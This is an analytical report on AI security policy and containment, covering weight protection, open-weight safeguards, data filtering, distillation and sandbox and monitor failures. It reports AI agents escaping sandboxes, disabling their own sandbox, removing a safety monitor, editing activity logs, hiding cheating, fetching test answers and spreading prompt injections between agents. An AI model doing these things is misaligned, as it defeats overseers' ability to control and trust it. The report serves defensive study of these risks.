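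SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights qualifies only if it results in death or injury. A report at that point may come too late to be useful, because the harm could occur long after the theft and be hard to trace to the stolen model. Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

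Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets specific limits on internal testing, such as a ban on internet access while a model's classifiers are switched off. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own use of a model, but lets them choose the safeguards. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, although under the Code signatories should consider risks throughout a model's life. A company could therefore have strong legal duties to protect a model's weights and still decide for itself how securely to test that model.

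### Do companies meet their own standards?

Most of the published evidence on this question comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under its standard. It also held several recognised security certifications. The certifications show that outside auditors had examined its general security practices, but not that its defences would stop a determined criminal group.

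Outside experts examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they suggested important improvements. It hasn't published their findings. It also acknowledged exceptions and bypasses in the controls, which it was trying to reduce, but didn't say how many there were or whether any affected access to the weights. Those details matter because a single exemption from two-person authorisation could be enough to let someone steal the weights.

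*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes several security lapses at Anthropic in 2026. In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began offering the model to selected organisations. In separate mistakes, Anthropic revealed information about the model early and published Claude Code's source code. None of these lapses was a reported theft of weights, and Anthropic could still cut off anyone who reached the model through the contractor. But RAND's list of attack routes includes both badly configured systems and suppliers with access, and a company that has trouble with these in one part of its business may have similar trouble in another.

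Companies can't disclose everything about their security without helping attackers, so Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its roadmap and gives the full version to its employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At its highest capability threshold, Anthropic also promises that at least one disinterested outside expert will review its Risk Reports. Such reviewers could check claims that the public can't, if they are allowed to test the controls as well as read about them.

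The lack of any confirmed theft of Anthropic's or OpenAI's frontier weights is weak evidence that their security works. According to RAND, most advanced groups that break into organisations go undiscovered for years.

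## Open-weight models: which safeguards remain when anyone can hold the weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack. Once the weights are public, any remaining protection has to work on computers the developer doesn't control.

### What a developer loses on release

As with a stolen model, the safeguards on the developer's servers do not apply when someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists monitoring, classifiers and user bans among these safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but users can trivially disable it.

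| Safeguard | Where it sits | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | Developer's servers | Gone, because nobody needs an account |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Developer's servers | Gone, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Withdrawing or correcting a faulty model | Developer's servers | Existing copies stay in use |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Stays until somebody removes it |
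| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Stays, and usually takes more effort to undo |
| Sandbox and egress control | Wherever the agent's code runs | Protect a user who sets them up |

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

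Further training can remove a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some open models have few refusals to remove. AISI encountered few when it tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later evaluated Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without refusing.

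### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the model's knowledge in place. An alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. The filter flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8–9% of the total. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

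The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. They first discarded many of the questions, because the longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't compare the answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their unrelated abilities showed no decline.

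The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing subject, for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times as much as models with defences added after pretraining withstood. Ordinary further training on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model, quickly undid the added defences but didn't affect the results of the filtering.

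But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, one of the added defences, helped against this by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful material. None of the defences held when the researchers both supplied such information and trained the model further.

Filtering also works much better on knowledge than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text does not reliably produce a model that resists harmful requests, perhaps because such behaviour doesn't depend on particular facts. If so, filtering would do little to prevent unauthorised actions. Hacking is difficult to filter for a different reason: attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses, so the best-tested safeguard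 for open weights may be least useful in cybersecurity.

### How durable is filtering?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would take less than $100 of computing if suitable training data were available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The safeguard's strength therefore depends largely on how scarce the removed information is elsewhere.

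Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of removing virus proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. Developers usually publish the weights of such models. The removal made the models worse at predicting virus proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. But training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance, for at most about $80 of computing. The protection was also uneven. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the lost performance in predicting sequences, so a good average could hide weak protection against other viruses.

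Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to strengthen filtering by removing individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For whole-document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. These ratios measure how much filtering slows learning during the original training, not how hard it is to restore the knowledge later. Token filtering was about ten times as robust to later training as a leading method of erasing knowledge from a finished model.

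In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. In a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much training text as after filtering alone. Nobody has shown that the same gain would apply to *Deep Ignorance*. If it did, a $50 attack would cost $1,000, which is still cheap for a criminal group that already had the data.

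Filters also discard a lot of useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the targeted material, but only 44% of what it removed was actually targeted material. The paper proposes training a model so that dangerous knowledge is confined to particular parameters, which the developer can then delete. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, this could yield two models, one without the knowledge and one with it for trusted users. The developer would still have to guard the weights of the second.

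Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Results for larger models are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the filtering in gpt-oss was ineffective. Researchers have also proposed encrypting parameters so that a published model runs only with an authorised key. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such ideas promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

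### How much time weight control buys

Guarding a model's weights keeps its abilities scarce only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. In October 2025, it had put the gap at about three months.

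In cybersecurity the lag seems slightly longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks testing individual skills. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025, so the lag had apparently shortened. A separate Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder in May, estimated 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October. These groups used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the lag has grown again.

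Even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better but was still far behind the closed models. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon an open model will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which produced some of the largest jumps it had measured.

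If a lag of four to seven months also held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. A thief would have to act quickly to gain much, because at the slowest speed in the earlier example, an equally capable model might be available for free before the copying finished.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the help of the best closed models, but a fix helps only once users install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit. A lag of a few months therefore helps an organisation that updates its software within days much more than one that takes half a year.

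### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also shorten the lag through distillation, training its own model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in breach of its terms of service. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on Claude's strongest areas, such as coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

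Each account made about 670 exchanges on average, which would be normal for a programmer, and a single request may also look harmless. Anthropic therefore looks for repetition and coordination across many accounts, much as OpenAI tries to assess whole cyber operations. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on the types of account the companies abused most often, shared technical evidence with other developers, and begun work on making Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model.

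Distillation also removes safeguards. The copying company trains its model on answers to questions it chose, and Anthropic thinks the resulting model is unlikely to retain Claude's protections. But the distilled model may also lack abilities that the original's classifiers and refusals keep out of its answers. The Decoder suggests distillation as an explanation for why Kimi K3 trails on offensive hacking, and these missing abilities could be part of the reason.

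Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly from technical details of the requests. The public can't check most of this evidence, and TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly at the time of its report. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and it used its findings to argue for US restrictions on advanced chip exports.

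Anthropic's broader claim, that the progress of these companies depends in significant part on American models, needs more evidence than a count of exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. They may have been unusually valuable, since in some of them Claude was prompted to write out its reasoning or grade other answers, but Anthropic doesn't measure how much they improved DeepSeek's models.

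### The argument over open release

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped his company in July. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he says that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

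Both have a point. Hugging Face's experience shows that skilled defenders benefit from open weights, but it is a technology company with the staff and computers to run a large model during an emergency. Its experience is weaker evidence that open weights would help a hospital that has neither, which is the case Papadatos is worried about.

Casper and colleagues also argue that outsiders can study a model much more thoroughly when they have its weights, as they did after DeepSeek published R1. They add that open release spreads control over AI, so that a few companies don't decide who may use it. AISI, which relies on open weights for some of its safety research, notes that customers also get a model the provider can't alter or discontinue. These benefits arise because no one controls the model centrally, which also makes misuse hard to stop.

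Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models has overtaken the debate about restricting the most capable closed ones. The measured lag between open and closed models supports this only in part. Restrictions won't keep an ability scarce for long, but a delay of several months matters if defenders use it. The lag also depends partly on decisions to publish, and it would grow if the leading open-weight developers stopped releasing their best models.

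Developers can also learn more about a model before deciding whether to publish its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still withdraw the model. Another option is to test versions deliberately altered to be harmful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for High capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such tests uncommon and warns that some models might enable serious misuse if published, whatever safeguards they carry. A reassuring result is only a minimum estimate of the danger, since outsiders can keep looking for better ways to alter the model long after its developer stops testing.

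## Whether containment can be relied on alone

Someone who runs an open-weight model may have little protection beyond the sandbox and network rules they set up themselves. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can combine several safeguards, but people disagree about which ones failed in the 2026 loss-of-control incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as failures of alignment, which they expect to become harder as models learn to reason covertly, and that cybersecurity specialists have largely blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. If the cybersecurity specialists are right, containment might be enough on its own once companies do it properly.

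### Ordinary errors

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that many sandboxes are so poorly built that escaping one proves little. He thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed that even an open-weight model from 2025, given suitable hacking software, could have made this kind of escape and broken into most networks.

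Alderson, a blogger who had written about sandboxing agents before the incidents, points to two mistakes OpenAI made with another group of its agents. OpenAI assumed that blocking one type of web request would stop the agents from sending data out. It also approved every address in a large cloud storage service, using a filter that relied on information the agents could change. Alderson says every security professional he knows would have rejected this design in a review. Anthropic said in August that it was setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests to Alderson that its earlier limits were weak.

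This view is harder to defend for flaws that nobody knew about. Several of the Artifactory flaws were previously unknown, so OpenAI couldn't have installed updates for them. CoSAI accepts that nobody can promise software without vulnerabilities. It asks for quick repairs, as little exposed software as possible, and another control wherever a repair will take time. Even without knowing about any flaw in Artifactory, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by not putting a complicated shared service between its agents and the internet.

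Even careful builders can overlook known problems. CoSAI describes a test in which nine frontier models faced a hardened sandbox. Some of them found a gap in its system-call filter, caused by a mistake that the kernel's documentation had warned about for a decade. CoSAI recommends checking before each run that a sandbox enforces its rules.

Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This weakens the view that containment is an engineering problem, because known methods only help if companies use them. OpenAI's network failed again in September, about six weeks after the company announced stricter controls. A realistic plan has to assume more failures, even if each one may look avoidable afterwards.

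### Openings in ordinary sandboxes

Some security specialists doubt that an ordinary sandbox can hold a model with strong hacking skills, even if a company configures it carefully. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a test in which such a model repeatedly escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine, but not from a minimal one built for security. Simpler virtual machines have less code for a model to search for flaws.

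Simplifying the virtual machine doesn't protect the software outside it. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* is a commentary from a security company whose researchers presented seven sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools. Trusted software outside the sandbox contributed to these escapes. Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard*, gives similar examples involving the coding tools Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. The agent got a trusted program outside the sandbox to run code the agent had written, without breaking through the sandbox itself.

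The SC Media commentary concludes that the boundary has to cover every system that trusts or acts on an agent's output. For a coding agent, this could include the developer's editor and the software that runs the tests, which is much more to defend than one virtual machine.

An air gap would remove most routes to outsiders. Olson thinks one would almost certainly have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking another company, but she acknowledges that air gaps are expensive, slow research down and may make tests less realistic. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that attackers can sometimes breach even air-gapped systems, through ingenuity or with somebody's help. OpenAI's move to offline training suggests that a developer can accept many of these drawbacks in a laboratory. Most customers can't accept an air gap, because they want agents that use outside services.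 Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) attribute many of the security problems of agents to this constant contact with other people's servers.

### Agents that influence one another

Isolation can also fail to stop agents from influencing each other. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents could leave each other instructions in a shared package service without escaping their separate sandboxes. Those instructions changed what the recipients did.

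Green compares the danger to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself between machines. An AI worm would need a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that passes the message on. In a passage Willison quotes, Green calls these the "two halves of a worm" and argues that email, Slack or shared documents could replace the package service. He also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although he had not seen such an injection outside experiments. The shared service doesn't have to belong to the developer. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions.

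A worm spreads if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. That average is the number of agents it can reach multiplied by the share that its message hijacks. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure Anthropic reported for single prompt injections, each hijacked agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others for the worm to spread. At 5%, it would have to reach more than 20. Training and classifiers can lower the success rate, and limits on whom an agent may write to reduce the number it can reach.

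The agents in July were far easier to recruit than these rates suggest, since more than 90% of those that had spent several hours on the message board joined the attack. But they were working on the same set of hacking exercises and had the same reason to cheat. A personal assistant that books travel would probably be harder to recruit, because it has little use for a note about how to fool a test. On the other hand, many customers use the same few models, so a message that hijacks one copy may well work on the rest.

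### Reach and authority

Brooker (2026) argues that the right way to control an agent's actions is to put it in a box, a strict layer of control outside the agent that limits both which tools it can use and what it can do with them. Sandboxes and allowlists mostly limit which tools an agent can use. CoSAI distinguishes between reach (whether an agent can get to a resource) and authority (what it may do there). The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation had legitimate reach, but nothing limited its authority to its own user's bookings.

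CoSAI wants each permission to specify who the agent is acting for, what it may do, which resource it may use and under what conditions. For example, a shop might let its agent refund one customer's order, up to $50, before the end of the day. The agent's credential carries these limits, and the payment service checks them on every request. A list of permitted domains alone would not stop the same agent from refunding any amount to anyone. Anthropic's fix to Cowork, which accepts only the session's own credential, is a simple limit on authority.

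Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, which could inherit permissions they don't need. CoSAI says an agent should receive no more authority than the agent that assigned its work, and that a service should refuse a request if it can't apply this limit. The SC Media commentary adds that an agent's belief that an action would help with its task should never count as permission.

Authority is harder to define for open-ended work. A shop can set a maximum refund, but a programmer who asks an agent to tidy up a project can't list every acceptable change in advance. The OpenAI coding agent that removed a safety monitor in October was apparently editing code it had permission to edit. A rule protecting the monitor would have stopped that change, but someone would have had to foresee the need for one. An agent can also do harm within its authority, such as by rewriting a test to hide an error,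 so training and monitoring are still needed.

### Weaknesses of conduct safeguards

Alderson objects to treating training and classifiers as complete security. He points out that in conventional security, nobody would consider a known flaw fixed if the repair worked only 99.99% of the time. He cites a benchmark in which prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2% of cases when attackers had 15 attempts, and estimates that an attacker would need about 500 attempts to succeed. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them give a roughly even chance of success, and the average number needed is about 740. Neither number would deter an attacker who can automate the attempts.

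A conduct safeguard can also interfere with a model that is trying to limit the damage from an attack. Willison describes an attack by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, on Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. Rehberger claims that it works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command. Rehberger recommends a sandbox, restricted network access and monitoring for agents that work unattended, and Willison agrees that a sandbox is essential if an attacker might target the agent.

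A model may also conceal misconduct. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) warn that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking only for himself. Olson cites a July report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every frontier model it had recently tested tried forbidden shortcuts and often didn't admit it.

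Concealment makes a monitor's miss rate hard to measure, because testers can count only the misses they discover. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen reports that OpenAI says it can't confidently estimate this rate for open-ended use.

In the test with nine models, newer models tried standard attacks more thoroughly than older ones but didn't find the gap in the system-call filter. CoSAI thinks safety training may have suppressed the search for such gaps. It warns that open-weight models may lack this restraint, and reports that one of them, Kimi K3, escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to fetch answers from GitHub.

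### How much two imperfect safeguards achieve

CoSAI recounts an early case, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a boundary and monitoring both failed. A simulated user had asked the model to escape from its container and send a message, and it did. It then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. The researcher found out from an unexpected email rather than an alert. Anthropic said the model had not reached its own weights or any internal system, so at least one outer boundary held.

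The chance that two safeguards fail together depends on how closely their failures are linked. Suppose, for illustration, that a boundary fails in 10% of attempts to cross it and a monitor fails in 5%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of attempts. If the boundary fails every time the monitor does, both fail in 5% of attempts, which is the maximum because the monitor fails in only 5%.

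The table shows the cases between these extremes, assuming that each run contains one attempt to cross the boundary and that the runs are independent.

| How often the monitor fails when the boundary has failed | Both fail, per run | Expected joint failures in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent failures) | 0.5% | 5 | 39% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 25 | 92% |
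| 50% (the maximum here) | 5% | 50 | 99% |

Even the best of these cases gives poor protection to a company that runs many agents. At 0.5% per run, the probability of at least one joint failure in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. Reducing that probability to 1% would require a joint failure rate of about one in 100,000. With the same monitor and independent failures, the boundary could fail in at most about one of every 5,000 attempts.

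Training can help by making attempts less common. If a model tried to cross the boundary in only one run out of 50, the joint failure rate would fall to 0.01% per run, and the chance of any joint failure in 1,000 runs would be about 10%. Halving the boundary's failure rate instead would leave that chance at 92%. Improving the model's conduct is therefore worthwhile even where the boundary is the main protection.

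The monitor's failure rate should also include mistakes by the people who receive its alerts. If staff wrongly dismiss one alert in five, a monitor that detects 95% of attempts leads to action in only 76%. The two safeguards would then fail together in 2.4% of attempts, even if their failures were independent. In a passage that Alderson quotes, Anthropic admits that its reviewers made this kind of mistake, sometimes dismissing automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

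Real runs may not be independent either, since agents may share what they learn. The average might stay at five joint failures per 1,000 runs, but the failures would tend to occur in large groups. Most batches of runs would then have none, so a company might go a long time without seeing a joint failure and conclude that its safeguards were better than they were.

A company can tolerate fewer joint failures when each could do more harm. Sourbut distinguishes an agent that breaks out of its sandbox from one that escapes fully, and he considers full escape hypothetical but perhaps not far off. OpenAI was able to cancel the run and repair its network after the September breach, but it might not be able to do so after a full escape.

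### What makes safeguards fail together

Safeguards that depend on the same software can fail together. A monitor that runs inside the agent's virtual machine shares its kernel, so an agent that takes control of the machine may be able to disable the monitor. In July, OpenAI's agents found credentials for the company's monitoring tool among the secrets they read. CoSAI also recommends making logs tamper-evident. For example, cryptography can link each record to the previous one, so a reviewer can detect a change without trusting the system that stores the log.

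The same problem arises when an agent can change its own boundary. CoSAI cites research in which Claude Code bypassed a list of forbidden programs, then turned off its sandbox when that blocked it. Both the list and the sandbox depended on settings the agent could bypass or change, so a company that counted them as two separate safeguards would overestimate its protection.

Two boundaries can also share a weakness if each trusts something that an attacker can influence. Willison describes a since-fixed vulnerability in ChatGPT that let a supposedly isolated preview insert content into the main page. OpenAI also allowed scripts only from approved sites, but attackers could use one of those sites to deliver their own code.

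Testers sometimes switch off several safeguards together. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the UK AI Security Institute on a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers were disabled and agents could act on the live internet with no boundary in between. A disabled classifier always fails, so if it were the only other safeguard in the example above, the joint failure rate would be the boundary's own 10%, 20 times the rate with two independent safeguards.

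When a hacking test requires the classifiers to be off, testers can still run a separate monitor that checks whether the agent stays within its assigned targets. OpenAI's August rules are a step toward this because they extend monitoring to all tests with tools. A monitor for hacking tests has to distinguish attacks on the assigned targets from attacks on other people's systems, which is harder than flagging every attack.

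A sufficiently capable and persistent model may defeat both the sandbox and the monitoring. The skill that helps it find a flaw in a sandbox may also help it work out what a monitor looks for, and a model with reasons to escape may have the same reasons to hide the attempt. In the institute's test, the Mythos 5 agent that attacked a stranger's GitHub project also edited the record of its earlier activity.

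Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in one run out of ten an agent has an impossible task and refuses to give up. In those runs the boundary fails 82% of the time and the monitor 32%, while in all other runs each fails 2% of the time. Across all runs, the boundary still fails 10% of the time and the monitor 5%. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail together in 0.5% of runs. But both are more likely to fail when the task is impossible, so they fail together in about 2.7% of runs, more than five times as often, even if their failures are independent within each kind of run. A company that tests its sandbox and its monitor separately, mostly on easy tasks, could likewise underestimate how often both fail together.

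A better test would give capable agents impossible tasks and measure how often the monitor misses a successful escape. In OpenAI's September breach, the network rule and the automatic stop both failed, but the monitor still worked.
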